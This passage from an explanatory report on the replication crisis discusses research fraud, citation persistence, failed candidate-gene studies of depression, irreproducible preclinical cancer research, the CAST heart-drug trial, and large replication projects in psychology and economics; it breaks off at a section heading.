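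Replicators can't tell a fabricated finding from an honest error, because the effect is missing from the new data in both cases. The six failed tests showed that signing at the top doesn't work, but they contained no sign of fraud. The usual warning signs wouldn't have helped a reader in 2012 either, because the insurance study had a huge sample and a tiny p-value. Larger samples and stricter significance thresholds protect against chance and make flexible analysis harder, but a fabricator can invent data for more people. Exposing this fraud required the raw data. In the largest scandal in social psychology, junior colleagues of the Dutch researcher Diederik Stapel reported their suspicions in 2011, and journals eventually retracted 58 of his papers.

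Fabrication probably accounts for only a small part of the replication crisis. Fanelli's *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009) pooled surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once. Some respondents will have lied, so the true figure is presumably higher, but it would have to be many times higher to match the roughly 70% of behavioural scientists who admitted to optional stopping. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence of fraud. Honest researchers could have produced the original ego-depletion and pen results with small samples, some luck and the ordinary analysis habits of the time.

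### What happens after a failure

A failed replication does little to change how other researchers cite the original finding. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations of papers that three large replication projects had retested in psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations of a failed finding acknowledged the failure.

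Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, and that interesting results attract citations. That seems plausible, but they compared fewer than 100 papers, and a few heavily cited ones can shift the average a lot. There is better evidence that citations don't change after a failed replication, because von Hippel (2022) found much the same with a different comparison in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* He traced the citations of 98 articles from 2008 that the 2015 psychology project had retested. A failed replication reduced an article's citations by 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, a difference that chance could explain. Fewer than 3% of the papers citing an original study also cited the replication.

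Many of the citing researchers may never have heard of the replication. The 2015 project reported all of its tests in one article, and someone who looked up a single study from 2008 would not necessarily have found it. Researchers are less likely to have been unaware of the replications in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (2021), in which Hardwicke and colleagues examined four prominent findings that large multi-laboratory tests had contradicted, including ego depletion and the pen experiment. After the replications, favourable citations of the original studies fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly. Most papers that cited the original did not mention the replication. Among those that mentioned it and still cited the original favourably, about half gave some argument for doing so, as Baumeister and Vohs had done, and the rest gave none.

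Some failures go almost unnoticed for decades. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger and two colleagues, describes a small group in the American Midwest that expected a great flood and a rescue by flying saucers. When neither came, according to the book, the members believed more strongly and began to seek converts. The case helped establish cognitive dissonance, the theory that people adjust their beliefs to reduce the discomfort of holding contradictory ones. *Prophecy Fails Again* (1962), by Hardyck and Braden, describes another group, whose members had spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear attack that never happened. Psychologists went on teaching the 1956 story even though this second group kept its faith without trying to recruit anyone.

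In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that the book's account is false. The flying-saucer group had looked for converts before the prophecy failed, and afterwards it soon broke up and its leader recanted. Kelly also found that the researchers who joined the group undercover had influenced events, and he argues that they knew their account was wrong.

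Dissonance theory does not depend on that one group, but one of its predictions also failed in a replication of a standard laboratory test. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), 39 laboratories asked almost 4,900 people to write essays, some of them against the writer's own opinion. Those who argued against their own opinion moved towards the view they had defended. But the theory predicts a larger shift in people who feel they chose freely to write the essay, and the laboratories found no such difference.

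## Candidate genes for depression and what genome-wide studies found

Even the largest replications in psychology rarely tested more than a few thousand people, but geneticists studying depression eventually had data on several hundred thousand. That was enough to retest, all at once, much of an older literature linking depression to particular genes. Flint and Kendler (2014), in *The Genetics of Major Depression*, reported that a 2013 search returned more than 1,500 articles and that researchers had tested almost 200 genes.

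### Why the serotonin transporter looked promising

Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in people's liability to depression. In the 1990s reading DNA was expensive, so researchers ran candidate-gene studies, which tested only a few variants in genes whose biology seemed relevant.

The most popular candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein that takes the chemical messenger serotonin back into nerve cells. Common antidepressants such as Prozac block this protein. A stretch of repeated DNA near the start of the gene, called 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long form. The short form makes the gene less active. Both forms are common, and laboratories could tell them apart cheaply. In 1996 researchers reported that people with the short form scored higher on neuroticism, a personality trait associated with depression.

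Later studies of depression itself had conflicting results. Flint and Kendler list five meta-analyses that tested whether the short form raises the risk. Three gave a significant result and two did not. The odds ratios ranged from 1.05 to 1.20. An odds ratio compares the odds of depression with and without a variant, so 1.20 means the odds are 20% higher with the variant.

### The rescue: a gene that acts only under stress

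Caspi and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of Life Stress on Depression*, suggested that studies might disagree because the short form does little by itself but makes people more vulnerable to stress. A study would then find an effect only if enough of its participants had been through hard times. Geneticists call this a gene-by-environment interaction. Evidence from three species supported the idea. Mice with a disabled transporter gene reacted more strongly to stress, monkeys with the short form had lower serotonin activity if they had grown up in stressful conditions, and people with it showed more activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, when they saw frightened or angry faces.

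Caspi's team tested the idea on 847 New Zealanders whom researchers had followed since early childhood. At 26, the participants reported stressful events since their 21st birthday, such as problems with money, housing or relationships. They also had a diagnostic interview for depression. Among those with four or more events, 33% of people with at least one short copy had been depressed in the past year, compared with 17% of people with two long copies. The gene had no clear effect on its own.

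This was a careful study by the standards of the time. The researchers also asked people who knew the participants about the participants' symptoms, and checked that events did not "predict" depression that had come before them. But the 17% was about five people out of 29, and the contrast with the other group would not have been significant by itself. The main tests used the whole sample, and most of their p-values were between .02 and .06. Caspi and colleagues wrote that speculation about clinical uses was premature until others had replicated the result.

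By 2018 other papers had cited the original paper more than 8,000 times. Researchers testing the hypothesis had more ways to find support for it because they could choose the kind of stress, the period, the measure of depression, and whether one short copy was enough. In a 2010 review, Caspi and his co-authors listed 32 later studies as supporting the hypothesis. By their own classification, risk rose with each short copy in 12 of these studies, one copy was enough in nine, and two were necessary in ten. Five found the effect only in women or girls. These are different claims, and a team that would accept any of them has several chances of a false positive.

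### What 103 studies looked like together

Duncan and Keller (2011), in *A Critical Review of the First 10 Years*, collected the 103 studies of this kind published from 2000 to 2009. Of the 47 that tested for a new interaction, 45 (96%) found a significant one. Of 37 attempts to replicate an interaction, ten (27%) succeeded. Selective publication would produce this gap, because editors may accept a study of a new interaction only if its result is positive, whereas a replication can interest them either way.

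The replications also seem to have been filtered. The successful replications had a median sample of 154 people, and the failed ones had a median of 377. If the interactions were real, larger studies should have succeeded more often. Seventeen of the 27 failures appeared in papers that also reported a new positive interaction. The other ten had a median sample of 1,019.

Whether the 5-HTTLPR finding replicated depended on how loosely one defined a replication. Two meta-analyses, each covering at most 14 studies similar to the original, found no support for it. A third covered 56 studies and found strong support, but it accepted hip fractures as a stressor and general distress as an outcome. Some of its studies included only people who had been under stress, so they could not compare the gene's effect with and without stress. Duncan and Keller pointed out that strict replications of a true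 finding should succeed more often than loose ones.

The third meta-analysis also reported a fail-safe number, estimating that 14 null studies would have to be missing for every published one to make its result nonsignificant. Duncan and Keller replied that the number of unpublished analyses matters more than the number of unpublished studies. A single team can produce many analyses by trying other stressors, outcomes and subgroups.

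The median sample across all 103 studies was 345 people. A later genome-wide study compared 135,458 depressed people with 344,901 others, and its strongest signal had an odds ratio of 1.044. Detecting an effect that size with 80% power takes about 34,100 people, half of them depressed. With 345 people, the power would be about 6%, hardly above the 5% false-positive rate, and about one in five significant results would point in the wrong direction.

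Interactions could be larger than direct effects, but they are usually harder to detect. Duncan and Keller calculated that if 5% of the tested interactions were real and power was 55%, then 63% of the significant results would be false positives. If only 1% were real and power was 10%, which they thought might be more realistic, 98% would be false positives.

### The test on several hundred thousand people

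In 2019 Border and colleagues tested the best-known candidate genes for depression. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander called their paper "a massacre" in his blog post *5-HTTLPR* (2019). Border's team searched the literature from 1991 to 2016 and found 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression. For 16 of these genes, most of the research focused on one variant. 5-HTTLPR alone featured in 38% of the studies.

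Border and colleagues registered their main analysis plan in advance. They used data from UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British volunteers, and from an international collection of depression studies. Sample sizes ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people across analyses. They measured depression in eight ways, including lifetime diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes. To test the stress hypothesis, they looked at childhood abuse, trauma in adulthood, recent trauma, neighbourhood deprivation, and whether a person's depression had followed a stressful event.

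They set a lenient significance threshold of .003, which corrected for testing 16 variants but not for testing each one in many ways. The expected numbers in the table are what chance alone would give at that threshold.

| Question | Tests | Expected by chance | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the variant affect depression directly? | 123 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Does its effect depend on stress? | 512 | 1.6 | 0 |

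Only one result passed, and it linked each copy of a variant of the gene COMT to current symptom scores about 1.7% lower. 5-HTTLPR did not pass any test.

Border and colleagues also tested the other common variants in and around all 18 genes, because some researchers had argued that earlier studies chose the right genes but the wrong variants. Only DRD2, the gene for a dopamine receptor, showed a link with depression, and only in the international data. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were.

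UK Biobank had not measured 5-HTTLPR directly, so the team inferred each person's version from neighbouring DNA, which was accurate at least 92% of the time in their checks. The volunteers were all of European ancestry, and many were recalling events from decades earlier. The data still showed known effects, such as childhood abuse raising the odds of a depression diagnosis by a factor of 1.66. Having the short form changed that effect by a factor of 0.99, with a p-value of .91.

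### Could poor measurement explain the null results?

Defenders of the stress hypothesis raised the serious objection that large studies measure depression and stress crudely. In their 2010 review, Caspi and his co-authors noted that almost all the failed replications had used brief questionnaires, while studies with interviews or objective records tended to succeed. Random measurement error weakens an observed interaction, so a small study with good measures can sometimes be more informative than a larger one.

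Duncan and Keller replied that poor measurement would not explain why failed replications were so often published alongside a new positive finding, or why those published alone came from the largest studies. Border and colleagues then simulated how bad the measurements would have to be to hide a real effect. They assumed an effect that a study of 1,000 people would have an even chance of detecting. A sample the size of theirs would have detected that effect almost every time, even if half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma had been decided by coin toss.

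They also checked whether the British data confirmed associations from a large genome-wide study. Three of that study's 16 strongest signals passed the same .003 threshold. The team had expected between two and seven to pass because the effects were so small.

*Conceptual Issues in Psychiatric Gene-Environment Interaction Research*, a letter responding to Duncan and Keller, argues that many supposed risk variants are really "plasticity" variants, which make people more responsive to both good and bad surroundings. If so, the benefits and harms could cancel out in a study of the gene's average effect. But an interaction test could still detect the difference in effect between good and bad surroundings. Border and colleagues found no interaction with their deprivation measure, which covered rich neighbourhoods as well as poor ones. They had no direct measure of warm parenting or other support,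 so the idea could still hold for those influences.

Supporters' own studies also tended to adjust poorly for age, sex or ancestry, as Keller (2013) argued in *Gene-by-environment interaction studies have not properly controlled for potential confounders*. Researchers typically allowed these factors to affect depression, but not to change the effect of the gene or of stress. A difference in how men and women respond to stress could then look like an effect of the gene. Border and colleagues repeated their analyses with this faulty adjustment and still found no significant interaction.

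Some of the candidate variants might well affect depression, since Flint and Kendler estimated that thousands of variants contribute to it. But any such effects would have to be far smaller than the candidate-gene studies reported, so the published claims are false findings by this report's definition.

### The same result for schizophrenia

*How genome-wide association studies (GWAS) made traditional candidate gene studies obsolete* (Duncan, Ostacher and Ballon, 2019) describes a similar test that Johnson and colleagues ran for schizophrenia. Variants in the most-studied candidate genes were no more associated with the illness than variants in comparison genes that nobody had proposed as candidates.

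DRD2 was a partial exception. It was an obvious candidate for schizophrenia because all effective antipsychotic drugs act on the receptor it encodes, and a large genome-wide study did find a strong signal there. But the signal came from a different part of the gene, and the variant that candidate-gene researchers had usually tested showed no convincing association. Duncan and colleagues also mention a few candidate genes for substance use that turned out to be correct. Biological knowledge therefore helped somewhat, but it was much too weak a guide to justify accepting results from small samples. Only about 1% of the variants associated with schizophrenia lie in the parts of genes that code for proteins, where researchers had most expected to find them.

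### What geneticists changed

Cheap genotyping chips meant that researchers no longer had to guess which genes to study. A chip reads hundreds of thousands of variants in each person, and researchers can infer millions more from these. In a genome-wide association study, they test every variant for a link with the condition. At the usual .05 threshold, testing a million variants that have no link to the condition would give about 50,000 false positives, so geneticists require a p-value below 5×10⁻⁸, which is .05 divided by a million.

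Small studies can rarely detect small effects at such a strict threshold. Detecting an odds ratio of 1.1 takes tens of thousands of patients, far more than one laboratory can recruit, so hundreds of researchers pooled their data in the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium. They also came to expect a discovery to include a replication, so a team would typically screen the whole genome in one sample and retest its best results in another.

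At first, genome-wide studies found almost nothing for depression. Flint and Kendler reviewed nine of them, the largest with 9,240 patients in its first stage, and only one claimed a significant result. That study began with 353 patients and found an odds ratio of 2.84, which fell to about 1.3 in the follow-up sample. Flint and Kendler judged the result a probable false positive because no other team had found the signal. Large samples and independent checks were still needed even with the strict threshold, but teams were now publishing their null results.

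As samples grew, real signals became clearer. Duncan and colleagues followed the strongest common-variant signal for schizophrenia through three studies:

| Year | Approximate sample | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7,000 | 4.8×10⁻⁸ |
| 2011 | 52,000 | 2.2×10⁻¹² |
| 2014 | 150,000 | 3.5×10⁻³¹ |

Larger studies of candidate genes, by contrast, had tended to find less evidence for them. Genome-wide results also let researchers predict, slightly better than chance, which people in a new sample have a disorder. These predictions are far too weak for diagnosis, but a list of false positives would predict no better than chance.

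A 2018 study found 44 regions of the genome associated with depression, none of which pointed to a classic candidate gene. The Psychiatric Genomics Consortium's latest study, *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025), compared 688,808 people who had depression with 4,364,225 who did not. According to the consortium's *For Researchers*, the participants came from 29 countries, and 293 of the 697 associations were new. The study found these associations even though some of the contributing studies relied on people's own reports of depression, but many of them may be with a broader condition than the one a psychiatrist would diagnose.

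### Why hundreds of papers did not add up

Low statistical power explains much of the failure. At 6% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a significant result multiplies the odds that a variant matters by only about 1.2. Ten such results in independent samples, with no failures hidden, would raise the probability that the variant matters from 1% to about 6%. Flexible analysis and unpublished failures would make the increase smaller.

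*Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment*, a review of 315 papers on gene-by-environment interactions from 2002 to 2015, found that about 70% used samples that had also appeared in other reports, which means the samples were not independent. Between 67% and 83% of the studies found significant interactions, depending on the type of environment, so a reader who counted the significant results would have thought the field was doing well.

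The plausible mechanism made matters worse. Alexander describes how researchers linked 5-HTTLPR to the amygdala, stress hormones, insomnia and even a tendency towards nostalgia. Each group tended to find the variant involved in whatever it was already studying. Many of these links came from similarly small studies with the same freedom in how to analyse the data, so they were less independent than they looked. A plausible mechanism is also easy to find when about 18,000 genes are active in the brain. Some companies based products on the claims. One popular test for choosing antidepressants used seven genes, including the serotonin transporter gene, although Border and colleagues had tested that gene's link with depression rather than with drug response.

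Some researchers changed their minds about candidate-gene studies. Laramie Duncan, who wrote the 2011 review with Keller, had earlier published one on depression. She and her colleagues later wrote that genome-wide results should entirely replace it and all the others.

Candidate-gene studies still appear. Jiang, Chen and Chen (2023), in *Candidate gene-environment interactions in substance abuse*, reviewed 44 studies, 38 of them positive. *Interactions of the CSF3R polymorphism and early stress on future orientation* (2024) cites Duncan and Keller's criticisms and uses a genome-wide screen to look for its candidate gene, which is an improvement on choosing one by its biology. Chmiel and Kopańska (June 2026), in *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, reviewed studies of whether variants such as 5-HTTLPR change the link between exercise and depression. They found mixed results,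 with effects typically limited to particular groups, such as one sex or people with a history of stress, and warned that few had replicated.

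## False findings in laboratory and clinical medicine

Medicine has an external check, a test whose outcome does not depend on the judgement of those who made the claim. Before a company can sell a new drug, it normally has to show in clinical trials that the drug helps patients. If the laboratory finding behind the drug was false, patients are unlikely to get better, however many papers support the finding. But trials come at the end of a long process. Begley and Ellis explained in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (2012) that cancer researchers wait especially long for results because their trials mainly measure survival.

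A false finding can do a lot of damage before anyone detects it. Researchers had reported that various drugs slowed disease in a mouse model of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control movement. A research institute later tested more than 100 potential drugs in the same kind of mouse and found that none worked. Eight of them also failed in human trials, which cost millions of dollars and involved thousands of people, according to Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*.

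### What the drug companies found

In 2011 scientists at the drugmaker Bayer described 67 projects, 47 of them on cancer, in which the company had tried to confirm published research on drug targets (the molecules a drug might act on). The heads of 23 laboratories filled in a questionnaire comparing the published data with their own. The two sets of data agreed completely in only 20% to 25% of the projects, and in almost two-thirds they disagreed enough to delay the project or, more often, end it. Findings from prestigious journals, or from several independent groups, were no more likely to be confirmed.

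Amgen's scientists got a worse result with 53 "landmark" cancer papers, confirming the findings of six (11%) over about ten years. When they could not reproduce a finding, they tried to contact the authors and exchange materials, and sometimes repeated the experiment in the original laboratory. Begley and Ellis reported that in the studies that failed, researchers had often analysed the data knowing which samples were treated, or had presented a single experiment that did not reflect all their results. Some of the papers had led to hundreds of others that built on the original claim without testing it, and some had led to clinical studies.

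These figures do not apply to all laboratory research. Amgen chose papers that reported something completely new, and it wanted findings to hold in additional experimental models, which is a harder test than repeating the original experiment. The companies also disclosed very little about the studies that failed or how they had tested them. This is a more serious weakness, because outsiders could not check the failures or find out which papers to distrust. Still, the companies had hoped to develop drugs from these findings, so they had little to gain from wrongly reporting that they failed to replicate.

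### The cancer biology project

Academic researchers then ran a public test, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. From 2013 to 2020 they tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012. They completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains why they could not complete the others.

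No paper described its experiments fully enough for another laboratory to repeat them without asking the authors. The data needed to plan a replication were public for four of the 193 experiments, and the team could not get them for 68% even after asking. The authors were very or extremely helpful with 41% of the experiments, but gave no help or never replied for 32%. One group agreed to share a piece of engineered DNA, but the two institutions had not finalised the paperwork after more than a year, so the replicators made the DNA themselves.

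Although reviewers had approved the plans in advance, about two-thirds of the experiments the team started needed changes once they were under way. In one, the tumour cells were supposed to glow inside living mice so that researchers could follow the cancer. The mice became ill, but the researchers could not detect any glow until they selected brighter cells and changed the timing. A replication took nearly four years on average from choosing the paper to publication, and the final cost was about $53,000 per experiment.

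The 50 completed experiments tested 158 separate effects. The table covers the positive effects for which the original paper gave numbers, with 101 in the first row and 97 in each of the others.

| Test of success | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Same direction as the original | 79% |
| Same direction and statistically significant | 43% |
| Replication effect inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 43% |
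| Original effect inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 18% |
| Statistically significant when both results are pooled | 62% |
| Replication effect at least as large as the original | 3% |

The first test is easy to pass, because chance alone would put half of the effects in the same direction as the originals. The second is more informative. Errington and colleagues calculated that about 87% of the replications should have been significant in the right direction if the original results had been accurate. The median effect fell by 85%, from 2.96 in the original experiments to 0.43 in the replications, on a scale similar to d. On a combined measure, 80% of the results originally reported as null replicated, compared with 40% of the positive ones.

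Small samples probably explain part of this shrinkage, as they do in psychology. The median original sample was eight. With four samples in each of two groups, a difference is significant only if d is above about 1.7. Researchers had also done little to guard against bias in the animal experiments. None of the 15 original reports mentioned blinding (keeping the experimenters from knowing which animals had received the treatment), and only one mentioned assigning animals at random.

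The team finished only about a quarter of the planned experiments, and nobody knows whether the others would have done better or worse. It ran most of the replications only once, and Errington and colleagues do not claim to have settled whether any of the original findings were true. Scientists also disagreed about what the failures meant. Before one replication, reviewers accepted that the team would have to use some different cell lines from the same type of cancer. When the result was not significant, they suggested that the different cells were the reason, an explanation that would need a separate test.

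### Ordinary experiments in Brazil

Bayer, Amgen and the cancer biology project all tested prominent or commercially promising research, which may contain more surprising claims than the average paper. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative tested more ordinary work in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026). Its researchers chose 60 experiments with statistically significant results from papers published by scientists in Brazil from 1998 to 2017, and assigned each experiment to three laboratories to repeat. The experiments each used one of three common methods: a colour test for living cells, a measure of gene activity, or a maze that tests anxiety in rats and mice.

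The laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications. A committee that had not seen the results rejected 53 of these, mostly for departures from the plan, unsuitable statistical units or samples that were too small. That left 90 replications of 45 experiments. Between 20% and 44% of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion. The 20% figure counts the nine experiments whose combined replications gave a significant effect in the original direction. The median difference between treated and untreated groups was 80% in the original papers and 8% in the replications.

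The replications had less power than the researchers had planned because their measurements typically varied about twice as much as those in the original papers. Selection for significance would produce some of that difference, because a sample that happens to vary little is more likely to give a significant result. Low power explains only a little of the failure to replicate. When the researchers kept only the 35 experiments with enough power, the share with a significant effect in the original direction rose from 20% to 26%.

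The replicating laboratories also often disagreed with one another. The typical difference between a replication's result and the original was about 1.2 times the difference between two replications. So some of these failures probably reflect how hard it is to get consistent results in different laboratories, not only errors in the original papers.

The check was also slow. In their 2019 plan, *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative*, Amaral, Neves and colleagues expected results in 2021. The pandemic and problems with suppliers delayed many experiments, and the journal *eLife* published the reviewed version of the results in July 2026.

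### Misidentified cell lines

Replication cannot expose an error that every laboratory shares. Cancer researchers do much of their work on cell lines, which are cells, often from one patient's tumour, that keep dividing in the laboratory. The oldest human cell line, HeLa, came from Henrietta Lacks, who died of cervical cancer in 1951. HeLa cells grow so fast that if a pipette carries a few into another culture, they can replace the original cells within weeks. The flask keeps its old label, and the cells may look as expected under a microscope. Researchers can also mislabel a flask. Laboratories then freeze the misidentified cells and send them to colleagues, who pass them on.

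The geneticist Stanley Gartler warned in 1966 that many supposedly separate human cell lines were really HeLa. About 50 years later, Serge Horbach and Willem Halffman found 32,755 papers that had used cell lines known to be misidentified, and estimated that about half a million other papers had cited those papers. Many of the conclusions may still be right, because some research, such as a study of how human cells copy their DNA, may not depend on which organ the cells came from. But a study of which drugs kill lung cancer does depend on it.

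In 2010 Boonstra and colleagues showed that three cell lines widely used to study a cancer of the oesophagus came from tumours of the lung, bowel and stomach. Researchers had already published more than 100 papers based on these lines, and the results had helped to justify clinical trials that were recruiting patients with oesophageal cancer.

If a drug kills one of these mislabelled cell lines, any competent laboratory that repeats the experiment with the same cells will find that it kills them. A larger sample, blinding and preregistration will make the result more convincing, but the cells will still come from the wrong organ. Errington and colleagues make the general point that a shared design fault can invalidate an original experiment and all its replications. Replicators can even introduce the fault by trying to match the original experiment closely. To make a fair test, the cancer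 biology team asked the original authors for cells and other materials that it could not buy, and Amgen exchanged materials for the same reason. This made it harder to blame a failure on different materials, but the replicators would also have received any mislabelled cells.

To find the error, a laboratory has to check the cells themselves, which it can do by comparing their DNA at several variable sites with DNA from the patient or with a reference database. The test is cheap and does not depend on how the cells respond to a drug. The cancer biology team posted the results of such checks with its data.

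### The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Survival takes a long time to measure, so doctors often rely on a quicker measure that they expect to predict it, such as cholesterol for heart disease. In the 1980s they did this with irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra beats. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed these beats very well, and many doctors prescribed them believing they would prevent deaths.

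The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested that belief. The researchers first gave the drugs to patients who had had a heart attack and had frequent extra beats. Only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed went on to the main comparison, where the researchers assigned them at random to keep taking the drug or to take a placebo. The drug had therefore already succeeded on the quick measure in every one of these patients. In April 1989 the organisers stopped this part of the trial early because too many people taking the drugs were dying. The final report, in 1991, gave these figures after an average of ten months:

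| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients. They even increased deaths from irregular heartbeats, which they were supposed to prevent. The laboratory finding that the drugs eliminated extra beats was correct and would have replicated, but the claim that eliminating those beats would save lives was false.

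Doctors could not easily have noticed the harm in their own practice. At these rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect about 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them. One extra death among people with damaged hearts would not look suspicious, and doctors could see on a heart recording that the treatment was working. In a small British trial in 1980, nine patients taking a similar drug, lorcainide, died, compared with one taking a placebo. The researchers thought this was probably chance. The manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results were not published until 1993, much too late to warn doctors.

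Vinay Prasad and colleagues use the term "medical reversal" for cases in which a better study contradicts an established practice. In 2013 they published a review of ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) contradicted it and 138 (38%) supported it. Researchers are more likely to run a trial of a practice they already doubt, so the 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole. But the review shows that CAST was one of many cases, and that doctors had often adopted a treatment before anyone had tested it properly.

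### Why drug trials fail

Phase II is usually the stage at which companies first test whether a drug works in patients. By about 2010, only 18% of new drug projects succeeded at this stage, down from 28% a few years earlier. The most common reason for failure was that the drug was not effective enough, but a failed trial is not always evidence that a laboratory finding was false.

However, a drug can fail even if the laboratory research behind it was sound. Begley and Ellis also blamed the cells and mice used in cancer research, which often resemble human tumours poorly, so a drug may cure the mouse and do nothing for the patient. They added that some early trials have no comparison group and that researchers may not know in advance which patients are likely to benefit. Companies also test many findings before starting a trial. When a finding failed at Bayer, the company usually ended the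 project, so those failures cannot explain why drugs later failed in patients.

Suppose companies start trials of 100 treatments, half of them based on false findings, and that 30% of the treatments based on true findings help patients and none of the others do. Then 15 treatments succeed and 85 fail. If more reliable laboratory research removed all the false findings beforehand, it would spare many patients a pointless trial, but 35 of the remaining 50 trials (70%) would still fail.

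Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare laboratory research to a diagnostic machine for identifying treatments worth testing in people. Based on the cancer biology project, they think it produces many findings that do not replicate. But they argue that researchers also need to know how well it detects real effects. A company that demands stronger laboratory evidence will run fewer trials of treatments that don't work, but it may also drop some that would have worked. Patients would probably never learn of those mistakes, because nobody runs trials of treatments already rejected in the laboratory.

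## What the large replication projects measured

Most findings in psychology and economics are never put through a test comparable to a drug trial. If a paper on how people bargain or remember is wrong, there are no patients whose failure to recover would reveal the error, so it can stay in the literature for decades. From 2011 onwards, groups of researchers set out to repeat whole batches of published studies to learn how often findings in a field would replicate. A few famous experiments were too small a sample to show this.

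### How a replication project works

If the organisers of a replication project pick findings they already doubt, their failure rate will be a poor guide to the rest of the field. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies from articles published in three leading journals in 2008. Its teams chose from a list, so they could avoid studies that needed rare participants or expensive equipment. The SCORE programme started with a random sample of 3,900 papers and randomly picked 1,500 as eligible, but its teams completed replications for only 164, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. As the set shrank, psychology's share of the papers rose from 24% to 35%. Nobody knows whether studies that are hard to repeat hold up better or worse than the others.

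A team then picks out one claim with a specific statistical result and asks the original authors for their materials. The team usually has to adapt some part of the study. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on what the original claim was about.

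The team also has to choose a sample size, and it will recruit too few people if it trusts an exaggerated published effect. The Open Science Collaboration planned around the published effects, with about 92% power on average to detect them. The economist Colin Camerer and his co-authors were more cautious when they repeated experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. They first tested enough people for 90% power to detect three-quarters of the original effect. If the result was not significant, they added enough people to reach 90% power to detect half of it.

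Before collecting data, the replication team writes down its method and planned analysis. In SCORE, an independent editor sent each plan to reviewers, including at least one of the original authors if they agreed, and the team then registered the approved version. Registration removes most of the analytic flexibility that produces false positives, and the review lets the original authors object before they know the result. A replication usually counts as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

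### The projects before SCORE

The table compares the 2015 psychology project, two projects that Camerer led, and Many Labs 2. In Many Labs 2, Richard Klein and a large group of psychologists each ran some of the same 28 experiments. They tested 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories.

| Project | Studies repeated | Number | Significant in the original direction | Replication effect as a share of the original |
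|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration, 2015 | Psychology articles from 2008 | 100 | 36% of the 97 originally significant | 49% |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2016 | Laboratory experiments in economics | 18 | 61% | 66% |
| Many Labs 2, 2018 | Classic and recent psychology findings | 28 | 54% | 25% |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2018 | Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | About 50% |

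The figures in the last column are only roughly comparable, because the teams averaged their effects in different ways. The success rates are also too imprecise to rank the fields. If two more of the 18 economics experiments had failed, the rate would have been 50%.

Many Labs 2 ran the same experiments in many laboratories and could therefore check whether findings failed only in some places. An effect that was absent overall tended to be absent everywhere, so the choice of participants is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

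### The dispute over the 2015 result

In 2016 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three co-authors argued in *Science* that the Open Science Collaboration had not shown psychology's replication rate to be low. Their first argument was about chance. In an earlier Many Labs project, 36 laboratories had repeated the same set of studies, and 85% of the findings replicated in the pooled results. Gilbert and his co-authors calculated that the rate would have been 34% if each study had been repeated only once, as in the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project.

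They also complained that some replications differed too much from the originals. For example, an American team replicating an Israeli study had replaced its military service scenario with a honeymoon. Finally, they found that about 60% of replications succeeded when the original authors had endorsed the plan in advance, compared with 15% of the others.

The 2015 team replied that Gilbert's group had made statistical mistakes and drawn causal conclusions from a correlation. Authors may be more willing to endorse a replication when they are confident of the effect, in which case endorsed studies would succeed more often regardless of how well the replications were done. The team said that optimistic and pessimistic readings of its data were both possible, but neither was yet justified.

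Many Labs 5 (2020) directly tested the complaint that replications were poor copies of the original studies. It repeated ten studies from the 2015 project whose original authors had raised concerns about the replication plans. Several laboratories ran each study with both the 2015 procedure and a revised one that experts had reviewed. The median correlation (r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation) was .37 in the original studies, .04 with the 2015 procedure and .05 with the revised one. Better procedures therefore made almost no difference for the studies where they should have helped most. Gilbert's point about chance is stronger, because a single replication with a modest sample can easily miss a small effect.

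### SCORE's replication results

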